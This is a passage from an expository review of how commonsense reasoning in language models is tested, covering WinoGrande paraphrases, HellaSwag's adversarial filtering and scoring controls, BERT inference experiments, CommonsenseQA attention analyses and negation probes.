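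The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted the outcome in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding language. Others had suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, but the organisers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Researchers later built tests in which a model has to recognise the correct explanation for its answer. As of 2022, models that could solve the schemas generally failed these tests.

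Kocijan and colleagues' broader argument is about transfer. The fact that a large object won't fit into a small container matters for packing a suitcase, following a story or programming a robot to load boxes. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be able to use the fact only in pronoun questions. (Whether WinoGrande scores predict performance on other tasks is something researchers can measure.)

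One objection to the claim that there was little evidence of common sense in language models is that it predates current models. The newest systems in Kocijan and colleagues' tables are GPT-3, from 2020, and UNICORN, a fine-tuned model from 2021. Kocijan and colleagues noted that Elazar and colleagues' analysis covered fine-tuned models but not later successes without fine-tuning. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original challenge without fine-tuning, although some of the questions were in its training text. The claim is therefore out of date as a description of today's models, and newer tests such as the car wash question apply paired scoring to models from 2026. However, the argument that a narrow test can't establish a general ability doesn't depend on which models are tested.

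Some later models still made mistakes on the original sentences. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 200 of them, removed five bad ones and tested leading models available in January 2025 on the rest. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed an item in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but the word "ink" is more closely associated with "pen". This is only one item, and those models are now nearly two years old, but the error is what one would expect from word association.

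### Paraphrasing WinoGrande

Gevers and colleagues created WinoWhat by paraphrasing WinoGrande so that the blank comes at the end of each question. One WinoGrande question says that Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. A paraphrase in this style would end "so the one with less time to get ready for school was ___". The researchers used five language models to draft the paraphrases, chose the best draft for each question, and corrected 433 by hand.

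Every model they tested on the full set did worse on the paraphrases. These are some of the results, as percentages correct on single sentences:

| Model | WinoGrande | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 |
| Pythia 1B | 54 | 53 |

The two Pythia models differ mainly in size. The larger one scored 9 points higher on WinoGrande but no higher on the paraphrases, so the gain didn't carry over to the new wording.

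Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the drop. Gevers and colleagues found none of the questions in Pythia's training text. They found 22 in the first Llama models' training text, but those models did not do significantly better on the 22 than on the rest. Gevers and colleagues concluded that WinoGrande leads researchers to overestimate models' reasoning.

However, Gevers and colleagues changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they used Trinh and Le's partial scoring, which depends on the probability of the words after the blank. The paraphrases have no words after the blank, so the researchers scored the probability of the candidate. Partial scoring leaves out that probability, which can mislead because a model may assign "Robert" a higher probability than "Samuel" regardless of the sentence. Gevers and colleagues consider the new score a more direct measure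 of whether a model has identified the right person, and suggest that using it could account for some of the drop. Scoring both versions by the probability of the whole sentence would help to show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

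## HellaSwag: choosing the right ending without reading the question

Each question in HellaSwag, another large test from 2019, describes a situation and offers four endings. One is the real continuation, and a language model generated the other three. Sakaguchi and colleagues made WinoGrande harder by throwing out easy questions, whereas Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) kept the questions and replaced the wrong endings until a model could no longer spot them. The situations came from video captions (25,000) and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles (45,000).

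In one of the video questions, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. In shortened form, the endings are:

- He holds up a razor and begins shaving.
- He eats on a ladder while still talking.
- He wipes somebody's face, and another man plays another person's flute.
- He switches off and shows himself via the washer and dryer, scrubbing the floor.

BERT-large, fine-tuned on other HellaSwag questions, gave the razor ending a probability close to 1, and that ending is correct. In another question, a man picks up a sharpening stone and a knife and explains how to sharpen the knife. BERT gave an equally high probability to an ending that reverses the objects' roles, in which he smooths the stone with the knife.

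### How adversarial filtering works

HellaSwag replaced an earlier test, SWAG, on which BERT had scored within about two percentage points of humans. Zellers and colleagues suspected that BERT was recognising machine-written text, so they trained and tested it on SWAG's endings with the situations removed. Its score fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%, while random guessing would score 25%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%.

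*SWAG* (2018) describes a filter meant to prevent this. It consisted of four small models that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its use of the 100 most common words. The filter kept replacing wrong endings until the models' accuracy fell from 60% to close to chance. BERT then found patterns they had missed. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT in place of the small models, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because the old language model's endings were too badly written for any selection of them to pass as real.

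For HellaSwag they used a better writer, the first GPT, and a stronger filter, BERT-large. The procedure, called adversarial filtering, runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT on the captions or articles and have it write many possible endings for each situation.
2. Attach several of these to each situation as wrong answers.
3. Split the questions at random, and train BERT on 80% of them to pick out the real ending.
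4. Run BERT on the other 20%, and swap the wrong endings it rejects easily for ones it finds harder.
5. Repeat with a new split and an untrained copy of the classifier until accuracy stops falling.
6. Show people the real ending with five machine-written ones, and replace any of the five that they find realistic.

The last step mattered a great deal for the video questions. Filtering had lowered BERT's accuracy on them to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%, so many of the "wrong" endings must have been reasonable. Several rounds of human checking raised the human score to 94%. The WikiHow questions needed less correction because their endings are about three times as long, which left more chances for GPT to produce something absurd.

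On the finished test, BERT-large scored 47.3% after fine-tuning on HellaSwag, and people scored 95.6%. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that such models are "rapid surface learners" of whichever dataset they train on. The SWAG-trained model's score supports this better than the 47.3% does, since the wrong endings were selected for the test because BERT had misclassified them.

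### Three scores and the answer-only control

A model without fine-tuning has to be scored by the probabilities it gives the endings, and there are three common ways to do this. Let *x* be the situation and *y* an ending of *n* words, *y*₁ to *y*<sub>n</sub>. The first score is the log-probability of the whole ending:

$$\mathrm{Total}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

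The second divides by length:

$$\mathrm{Average}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

The third is the PMI score from the discussion of walking and shoes, which measures how much the situation raises the ending's probability:

$$\mathrm{Gain}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

Suppose the situation is "Ana comes home with mud all over her shoes. She ..." and the intended answer is the second ending below. The log-probabilities are invented, and bold marks the ending chosen under each score.

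| Ending | Words | Total | Average | log *P*(*y*) without the situation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sits down | 2 | **−4** | −2.0 | −4 | 0 |
| takes off her shoes and leaves them by the door | 10 | −12 | **−1.2** | −17 | 5 |
| eats the mud | 3 | −14 | −4.7 | −22 | **8** |

The total favours "sits down" because it is short. The gain favours "eats the mud" because that phrase is very improbable on its own but much less so after a mention of mud. Only the average gives the intended answer.

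The answer-only control tests whether the model needed the situation to choose the right ending. The tester deletes the situation, scores the endings again in the same way, and counts how many answers are still right. Any accuracy above chance must come from the endings themselves. In this example, the averages without the situation are −2.0, −1.7 and −7.3. The model still picks the second ending, so its correct answer is no evidence that it connected the mud with taking off the shoes.

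Averaging, in turn, tends to favor long endings, because later words in a sentence are easier to predict than early ones. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, found that Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was. Li and colleagues report that always choosing the longest answer does no better than guessing, so the bias probably affects individual questions more than the overall score.

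### Larger models also get better at guessing from the endings

Li and colleagues applied the control to four benchmarks, using DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same text. None of them had any fine-tuning. These are Gopher's results, in percentages, scored by the average log-probability. The human figures come from each benchmark's own paper or leaderboard:

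| Benchmark | Chance | Answers only | Full question | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 95 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 95 |
| SocialIQA | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 84 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 94 |

On PIQA, reading the question raised the score by only about 7 points. On SocialIQA and WinoGrande, the answer choices alone gave almost no clue to which was correct, so Gopher's lower scores on those tests are better evidence of what it had learned than its higher scores on HellaSwag and PIQA.

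The smaller models show how the control changes the picture of progress. These are their HellaSwag scores:

| Parameters | Endings only | Full question |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| 117 million | 29.2 | 33.5 |
| 417 million | 35.6 | 44.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2 | 56.7 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4 | 69.5 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 | 79.1 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the full score rose by 51 points and the endings-only score rose by 31. On WinoGrande, the full score climbed from 51.3% to 71.1%, while the answer-only score stayed within about 2.5 points of chance at every size. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge common sense by the gap between the two scores. On HellaSwag that gap grew from 2 points to 22, so the larger models made more use of the situation. The gap may understate how much they used it, because a model can use the situation on a question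 that it could also have answered without it.

Evaluation choices unrelated to common sense changed the scores almost as much. Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with different scoring formulas and prompt layouts, and scored the answer either alone or together with the question. The model's score ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, but varied by only 4.6 points on SocialIQA and 2.3 on WinoGrande. The scoring formula mattered most. The HellaSwag range is about twice the gain that would have come from increasing the model to Gopher's size, so scores from papers that used different formulas are hardly comparable.

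Showing Gopher solved examples beforehand made little difference to its scores, except on SocialIQA. With 64 examples, its HellaSwag score rose by 0.2 points. Its SocialIQA score rose by about 7, which Li and colleagues attribute to the unnatural wording of that benchmark's questions.

They also estimated that, if the trend with size continued, a model would need 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag, about 100 trillion on PIQA, over 2,000 trillion on WinoGrande and more than a million trillion on SocialIQA. Zellers and colleagues had similarly forecast in 2019 that reaching human-level performance on HellaSwag would take 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics chip unless algorithms improved. Both forecasts held everything but scale constant, but other factors changed too. Using the average, Chizhov and colleagues measured 84% on HellaSwag for Qwen 2.5, which has about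 a ninth of Gopher's parameters. When they showed it all four endings and asked for the number of the best one, it scored 92%.

### Faulty questions and GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, inspect all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. They told it which ending was supposed to be right. It reported these faults:

| Fault | Share of questions |
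|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| The situation is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| At least one wrong ending is ungrammatical | 39.4% |
| The right ending is ungrammatical | 6.1% |
| Another ending is just as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| No ending is plausible | 4.1% |

In nearly all the video questions, the description of the situation was ungrammatical. One question describes a man sitting on a roof, under the label "Roof shingle removal". The four possible endings have him wrapping a pair of skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube or pulling up roofing. Ripping off tiles and pulling up roofing both fit, but only one is scored as correct.

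In the revised version of the study, two people and a different model checked 100 questions. The two people agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question contained an incoherent wrong ending, and they seldom named the same endings as valid alternatives. They agreed on grammar in 73% to 86% of cases. The figures for grammatical faults are therefore fairly reliable, but the 84.5% and 21.1% figures depend heavily on who is judging.

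The researchers then ran ten models from 2023 to 2025 with and without the situations. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. Replacing the situation with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, gave similar results. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong both times, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the answer key. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right from the endings alone.

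Chizhov and colleagues infer that the situation plays no decisive part in about 68% of cases, which is more than the figure can show. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, was right on 87% of questions with the situation and about 65% without it. Its two sets of answers matched on 74% of questions, but two unrelated runs with those scores would match on about 58%, because both are often right. The 65% score is a bigger problem for the test, since a model that can't see the situation should score 25%.

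GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag intended to keep only the usable questions. Filtering first removed questions with a nonsensical or ungrammatical situation or right ending, and those with an ungrammatical wrong ending. It also removed questions where Claude's answer differed from the answer key, or where Claude rated another ending as equally good or none as plausible. A nonsensical wrong ending, the most common fault, was not a reason for removal. Later steps removed questions whose endings differed too much in length, then any that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the situation, which left 1,525 questions. The large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the small ones scored lower. Without the situations, the small models scored below chance.

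That last result doesn't show that GoldenSwag is free of clues. Chizhov and colleagues had removed the questions that these ten models could answer from the endings, so the models' endings-only scores had to fall. It would be fairer to test a model that wasn't used in the filtering, and a stronger model might find clues that these ten missed, as BERT did with SWAG.

### Rejecting a bad ending can take common sense

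One of HellaSwag's machine-written endings is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A model that gives this ending a low probability without seeing the situation may have learned something true about driving, so scoring above chance from the endings alone does not necessarily depend on an artefact.

Other endings are easy to reject for reasons that have little to do with everyday life. The one with the flute is barely coherent, and wrong endings contain grammatical errors far more often than right ones. BERT scored 60.4% on SWAG with no situation and shuffled words, which can hardly reflect an understanding of events. Gopher wasn't trained on HellaSwag, so it can't have learned the test's quirks from training on it, but it could still assign a higher probability to a person's sentence than to one by a language model from 2018. Its 57% probably reflects both knowledge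 of the world and sensitivity to bad prose, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing people on the endings alone would help by showing how much a reader with ordinary common sense can get from them.

A model may also work out what the missing situation was. Two of the four endings in the roof question mention tiles or roofing, a strong hint about where the man is. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, looked for this kind of inference. They gave four open models all the endings at once, without the question, after a few solved examples. Llama 2 70B chose correctly on HellaSwag 58.5% of the time. To test for memory, they supplied the question but made the four options identical or blank, so only a model that remembered the answer's letter could succeed. In nearly every case, the models did no better than guessing.

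Balepur and colleagues then asked the models to guess the missing question and answer their own guess. On HellaSwag, three of the four models chose the right ending more often this way than when they chose directly. On ARC, a school science test, the researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama had reached the right answer through a usable question of its own, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question from its answer choices takes real reasoning, but the researchers found that it couldn't explain all of the models' success, and a model that can do it when asked may not do it unprompted.

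Whether the red-light answer counts as an artefact depends on what HellaSwag is meant to test. If it is a general test of knowledge about everyday life, a model can fairly get credit for rejecting the two-second stop. But Zellers and colleagues built it to test whether a model can work out what follows from a particular situation, and for that purpose the answer should not earn credit, even if there is a sensible reason to reject the stop.

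Balepur and colleagues recommend building tests from pairs of questions, as Levesque did. For example, both questions in a pair could offer the endings "he picks up a razor" and "he picks up a fork", with one question describing a man with foam on his face and the other a man who has just sat down to dinner.

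## Robins and birds: does BERT infer properties or absorb co-occurrences?

Paired questions can show whether a model uses the situation described in a question, but not how it acquired its knowledge. BERT gives "fly" a relatively high probability in "Robins can ___". It may have learned this because "robins" and "fly" often appear together in its training text, or it may have inferred it from text saying that robins are birds and that birds can fly.

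Because of reporting bias, a model that learns only the connections it reads will miss most of common sense, however much text it trains on. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) tested whether BERT also infers connections it hasn't read, by adding sentences to its training and measuring what else it learned from them.

### Adding a premise during training

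Systematic inference, the standard that the knowledge view sets for reasoning, means applying a general rule to new cases. Porada and colleagues tested one rule, which logicians call downward monotonicity:

$$(A \text{ is a } B) \wedge (B \text{ has property } C) \Rightarrow (A \text{ has property } C)$$

Robins are birds and birds can fly, so robins can fly. (For everyday properties the rule has exceptions, such as penguins.)

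They took 711 examples from a set of about 30,000 that Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) had built for *Leap-Of-Thought*. Each example had a control, a wrong answer of the same general kind. The control for "Robins are birds" was "fish", and the control for "Robins can fly" was "swim". The experiment ran as follows:

1. Pretrain a small version of BERT from scratch for a million steps, and save a copy every 50,000 steps, which gives 20 copies.
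2. Take one copy and replace 20 of the 256 sentences in a training batch with premises such as "Birds can fly", hiding the last word for the model to predict.
3. Update the model once on that batch.
4. Measure how much the probability of the conclusion's last word has changed, and do the same for the control.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 two hundred times with each copy. For a word *h*, the change is:

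$$\mathrm{Gain}(h) = \log P_{\text{after}}(h) - \log P_{\text{before}}(h)$$

If BERT applied the rule, training on "Birds can fly" should help "Robins can fly" more than "Robins can swim". If BERT learned the rule during pretraining, this advantage should grow from the early copies to the late ones.

It did not grow. The table uses the robin to stand for the average of all the examples:

| BERT trained on | Tested with | Right word's gain compared with the control's |
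|---|---|---|
| Birds can fly | Birds can ___ | larger |
| Birds can fly | Robins can ___ | the same by the end of pretraining |
| Birds can fly | Robins are ___ | smaller throughout the second half |
| Robins are birds | Robins are ___ | larger |
| Robins are birds | Robins can ___ | smaller |
| Robins are birds | Birds can ___ | smaller |

BERT learned the sentences it trained on, but learning them did not make it favour the conclusions. Its preference for the right words over the controls did grow over the whole of pretraining, so it was acquiring this knowledge somehow. Porada and colleagues concluded that the knowledge came from surface co-occurrence patterns.

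The earlier preprint, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), describes the third row's result more vividly, reporting that training on "birds can fly" raised BERT's estimate that robins are fish more than its estimate that robins are birds. This is odd, but it isn't a failure to apply the rule, because "robins are birds" doesn't follow from "birds can fly". The second and fifth rows are better evidence of whether BERT applies the rule, since they test the conclusion the rule supports.

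### Does the result rule out inference?

A larger gain for "fish" does not mean that BERT came to think robins were fish. The gain depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a word that starts out improbable can gain a lot from a tiny change. These numbers are invented:

| Completion of "Robins are ___" | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.0200 | 0.0220 | 0.10 |
| fish | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.18 |

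"Fish" has the larger relative gain, although "birds" gained ten times as much probability and is still 18 times as likely. In the published version of the study, Porada and colleagues acknowledge that the controls' lower starting point could partly explain their larger gains. They therefore also checked how highly BERT ranked the words, using mean reciprocal rank, and found no visible difference between correct words and controls when they trained on the category's property and tested the conclusion. But a single update changed this measure by only around 0.0003 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference would be hard to see.

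BERT had also learned the conclusions only weakly. Their average log-probability stayed roughly between −10.5 and −9, which is a probability between about 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 8,000 if the logarithms are natural. A few very poor predictions can greatly lower such an average, but it suggests that in many of the examples BERT had little knowledge whose origin one could trace.

Porada and colleagues did not count how often "robins" and "fly" appeared together in the training text or check whether those counts predicted what BERT learned. They reached the co-occurrence explanation by ruling out only one alternative, inference by a single rule that shows up after a single update. They listed the single rule and the single update among their limitations, and noted that larger models might behave differently.

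BERT can also learn to use the rule. Talmor and colleagues designed a task in which a model reads some statements and decides whether another is true. For example, it reads that mammals have belly buttons and must decide whether a whale has one, without being told that whales are mammals. When Porada and colleagues fine-tuned their final BERT on this task, it scored 0.89, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

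Talmor and colleagues had got almost the same score, 88.8%, from RoBERTa-large. The model scored 65.2% when they removed the statements, and 99.7% when they kept the statements and added the missing fact about whales. They also tested the model separately on the facts it had to recall. It scored 99.7% on questions that depended on facts it had right, and 13% when it had all the relevant facts wrong. We would expect this from a model that applies the rule consistently to whatever it recalls, right or wrong.

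However, RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on about 31,000 examples made with this rule. The test used different animals and objects, so RoBERTa couldn't have memorised the answers, but the fine-tuning may have taught it the rule. Another version had been trained only on yes-or-no questions about the world and, separately, on reasoning from stated rules. Adding the statements raised its score from 65.4% to 79.1%, so it could partly combine the two skills without training on examples that combined them.

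The results on fine-tuning and pretraining are therefore compatible. Porada and colleagues' BERT improved on the whale task during pretraining, from 0.81 after 50,000 steps to 0.89 after 950,000, probably because it was learning more facts about categories. Once fine-tuned to do so, it could combine those facts with a rule when the premise was in the input. The experiment with added premises was a harder test because BERT had to apply the rule unprompted while it was learning.

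### How CommonsenseQA was built

A second line of evidence comes from how BERT uses its knowledge to answer questions in CommonsenseQA, a dataset that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) designed to require more than association.

CommonsenseQA builds its questions from sets of three ConceptNet concepts that have the same relation to a fourth. A waterfall, a bridge and a valley, for example, are all linked to a river by location. Crowdworkers wrote three questions that mentioned the river, each with a different one of the three as its answer. One asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the answer is the waterfall. The workers also added two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to the river ("pebble") and one of their own ("mountain"). They were told to avoid obvious giveaways, such as using "open" in a question about a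 door.

Most of the wrong options are also related to the river, so a model can't find the answer just by picking something associated with rivers. When the researchers replaced the carefully chosen wrong options with random concepts from ConceptNet, fine-tuned BERT-large scored 92.3%. With the original options it scored 55.9%, compared with 88.9% for people and 20% for guessing.

The method left shortcuts in some questions. In a sample of 100, about a third had surface clues. In one, the words "laughs" and "good sense of" point to the answer "humor". BERT got 77.7% of these questions right, but 23.8% of those where the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong option met one of them. Ten people also wrote more than 85% of the 12,247 questions, so a fine-tuned model could have learned their habits.

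### Links between the question and the answer

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, looked inside BERT for the connection between the idea in the question and the idea in the answer, such as "river" and "waterfall". The version of BERT they used has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. For every word, a head calculates how much to draw on each of the other words in building that word's representation in the next layer. The weight from word *i* to word *j* is:

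$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q*<sub>i</sub> and *k*<sub>j</sub> are lists of *d* numbers that the head computes from the two words, and the weights from any one word add up to 1. The strength of the link is the weight from "waterfall" to "river". A large weight may not affect the answer, so Cui and colleagues also estimated how much the model's output changes as the weight rises from zero to its actual value.

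The first test was whether the answer was linked more strongly to "river" than to any other word in the question. With random weights, this would happen for 10.5% of questions. In BERT before fine-tuning, it happened for 46.8% of questions in the best head, but only 12.4% on average across all 144 heads. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 49.2% and 17.4%. So some heads pick out the relevant idea after pretraining alone, although a head that simply favoured nouns would also beat random weights.

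Next, they compared the five options for each question. With the fine-tuned model, they counted how many of the twelve heads in the top layer gave the right option the strongest link to the idea in the question. Some of the results were:

| Heads favouring the right option | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 20.9% |
| 1 | 135 | 28.2% |
| 3 | 132 | 53.8% |
| 6 | 88 | 68.2% |
| 9 | 57 | 93.0% |
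| 12 | 36 | 100% |

The pattern is strong, but the links may be a result of BERT's choice as much as a cause of it. By the top layer, the representation of "waterfall" already contains information from the rest of the question, including the part about catching water in a cup. If BERT selected the waterfall because of that part, it might then link the waterfall more strongly to the river. ConceptNet's own link can't distinguish the waterfall from the bridge and the valley, because all three have the same one.

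Cui and colleagues also switched off attention heads. Accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads whose links best matched the right answers, which is better evidence that BERT depends on those heads. But the drop may not be due to losing those links, since one head can have several functions.

To rule out simple word association, they counted co-occurrences in a million Wikipedia articles. The correct option was the one that appeared most often with the question's main concept in only 18.2% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. They concluded that BERT was using relevant commonsense knowledge and not superficial patterns. But the way CommonsenseQA was built makes a figure near 20% likely, since nearly all the options are related to the main concept, here "river". The count also ignores the question's other words, such as "catch water", which may well be associated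 with "waterfall".

The two studies tested different things, so this conclusion need not contradict that of Porada and colleagues. A model can link "river" and "waterfall" in a way that is relevant to a question, and more subtle than a word count, without using any rule about rivers. On the knowledge view, Cui and colleagues found evidence that models use knowledge, while Porada and colleagues looked for reasoning and did not find it.

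### Larger models trained on premises

Experiments since 2024 support the narrower finding that models often fail to draw conclusions from facts they learned separately, but not the stronger claim that language models acquire this kind of knowledge only from co-occurrence.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, came closest to the original method. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, at several points and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. Each update on a passage raised the probability of its sentences, paraphrases of them, and statements that combined several of them. The combined statements gained least. OLMo gained no more from a passage after training on 1.5 trillion word-pieces than after 170 billion, which agrees with Porada and colleagues' result. But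 the version with 7 billion parameters gained more than the one with 1 billion, so a result from a model as small as BERT may understate what larger ones can do. The researchers measured only the probability of correct phrases, without a control, so some of the gain on combined statements could come from familiarity with the passage's vocabulary.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested the robin rule on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They disguised real facts with nonsense words so that the model could not already know the answers. For example, if gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. After fine-tuning on the premises, Gemini drew some of the conclusions, but it usually did better when the same documents were in the prompt. It had the most trouble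 when the only fact it was trained on about a category was the larger category it belonged to. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped in this case, which is the purest version of the robin problem. Results improved overall when the training documents also included conclusions that a model had already worked out.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the facts form a chain about invented people. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on hundreds of such facts. The models could recall each fact, and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Whether they could answer directly depended on where they had learned the facts:

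| Where the model met the two facts | Direct answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | no better than chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | successful |
| The prompt | successful |
| One in pretraining, the other in fine-tuning | often successful |

The last row matters most for common sense. A model that learned in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. None of its training text connected Kevin with Python's creator, so co-occurrence of the two can't explain the answer.

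*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a model can combine a new fact with an old one but not with another new one. The evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. These models could combine two facts only if training had already included combinations in which the second fact came second. To infer that robins can fly, for example, a model's lower layers work out that a robin is a bird, and its upper layers then have to look up what birds can do. But when the model learned "birds can fly" as a single fact, the lower layers did the lookup and the upper layers only passed on the answer. Failures fell substantially when the upper and lower layers shared parameters, so that the same parameters were applied twice. In a large model, well-known facts such as who created Python have probably appeared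 in many combinations during pretraining, whereas a newly trained fact has not.

Large models are unreliable at recalling and combining even familiar facts when they can't write out their steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of open models, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. They combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, although they had learned every fact involved. When the facts were in the prompt, they combined up to three facts at least 94% of the time. Smaller models can fail even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, under this condition, models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion word-pieces, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years.

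Other results suggest that it matters how a model stores a fact, as well as whether it does. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models on examples such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents. They then asked for Munich's animal, which a model could get right only by using what Paris and Munich have in common. They did the same with 69 other relations and eleven models of up to 27 billion parameters.

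The models extended the new labels well for some relations and badly for others. The best predictor of success was whether a simple weighted sum of the numbers in a model's representation of "Paris" could identify Europe. Within each model, this measure correlated with success across the relations at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for how well the model recalled the original facts. Training on one case can therefore change a model's answer about another that it has never seen with the new label, which is the kind of spread that Porada and colleagues looked for in BERT. But the model may give Munich the crab label because its representation of Munich resembles its representation of Paris, without using a rule about Europe. Sloman classed inference from similarity as associative.

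## Negation and exceptions: questions where the usual association is wrong

A model can complete a typical example such as "Robins can ___" with "fly" either by applying a rule about birds or by recalling which words go together. To separate the two, a tester needs to ask about a bird that can't fly, or about what birds cannot do. The usual association then gives the wrong answer, so the model has to set it aside to answer correctly.

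The best questions, like the one about Ana's walk on the sand, describe a situation that people seldom write about but can be answered using facts the model has.

### "Birds can" and "birds cannot"

Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, made the association wrong by adding "not" to fill-in-the-blank questions, including almost 3,000 about commonsense facts from ConceptNet. In a second experiment, they put a misleading word, or misprime, before the question. These are BERT-large's top answers for one example, with the published log-probabilities converted on the assumption that they are natural logarithms:

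| Sentence | Most probable words |
|---|---|
| Birds can ___ | fly (0.61), sing (0.10), talk (0.06) |
| Birds cannot ___ | fly (0.74), sing (0.03), speak (0.02) |
| Talk? Birds can ___ | talk (0.82), fly (0.08), speak (0.02) |

In a more extreme case than most, BERT gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot" than after "can". Across the ConceptNet questions, BERT-large's top answer stayed the same 31% of the time when "not" was added. The rest of the ranking changed little, with an average correlation of 0.89 between the original and negated questions.

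For the misprimes, Kassner and Schütze used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. On the 146 ConceptNet questions, it fell as follows:

| Text placed before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random word | 47.9% |
| The right answer to a different question of the same type | 40.4% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly | 17.1% |
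| The same wrong answer, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | 29.4% |

A random word was enough to halve the score, so some of the drop probably came from the odd format and not from the word's meaning. However, BERT made the same kind of mistake in at least one natural sentence. When asked which city "Tancred, regent of Antioch" had helped to conquer, it answered Antioch instead of Jerusalem. Kassner and Schütze assumed that people would ignore the misprimes but did not test any people.

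Researchers suspected that BERT handled "not" badly because negative sentences are rare in its training text. To test this, they trained a new BERT on invented sentences, half of them negative. It got about 90% right on sentences it had seen but only 20% on new ones, whether positive or negative. Because the model failed to generalize on both kinds, the result is weak evidence about negation in particular. After fine-tuning to classify sentences as true or false, the model scored 100%.

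### Did BERT understand "not"?

In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected that "Birds cannot fly" is a natural thing to write. Someone might say it about ostriches, or to contradict it. People have much less reason to write that birds cannot breastfeed, although that is true. A model trained to predict text may therefore be right to complete "birds cannot" with "fly", even if it has learned that birds fly.

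Their own test supplied a context that ruled out one answer, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___." The best model, a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb ("draw" in this example) in about 8% of cases, compared with about 52% when the first sentence was positive. Most of the other models, including BERT without this fine-tuning, also responded to the negation.

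The fine-tuned BERT-large still often failed to apply "not" when the excluded verb was the one it had the strongest association with. Gubelmann and Handschuh chose each excluded verb by its rank in the model's own predictions for that person. When the verb was the top prediction, the model wrongly repeated it almost 40% of the time, but the error rate fell to about 2% when the verb ranked about fiftieth.

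### Why exceptions are part of common sense

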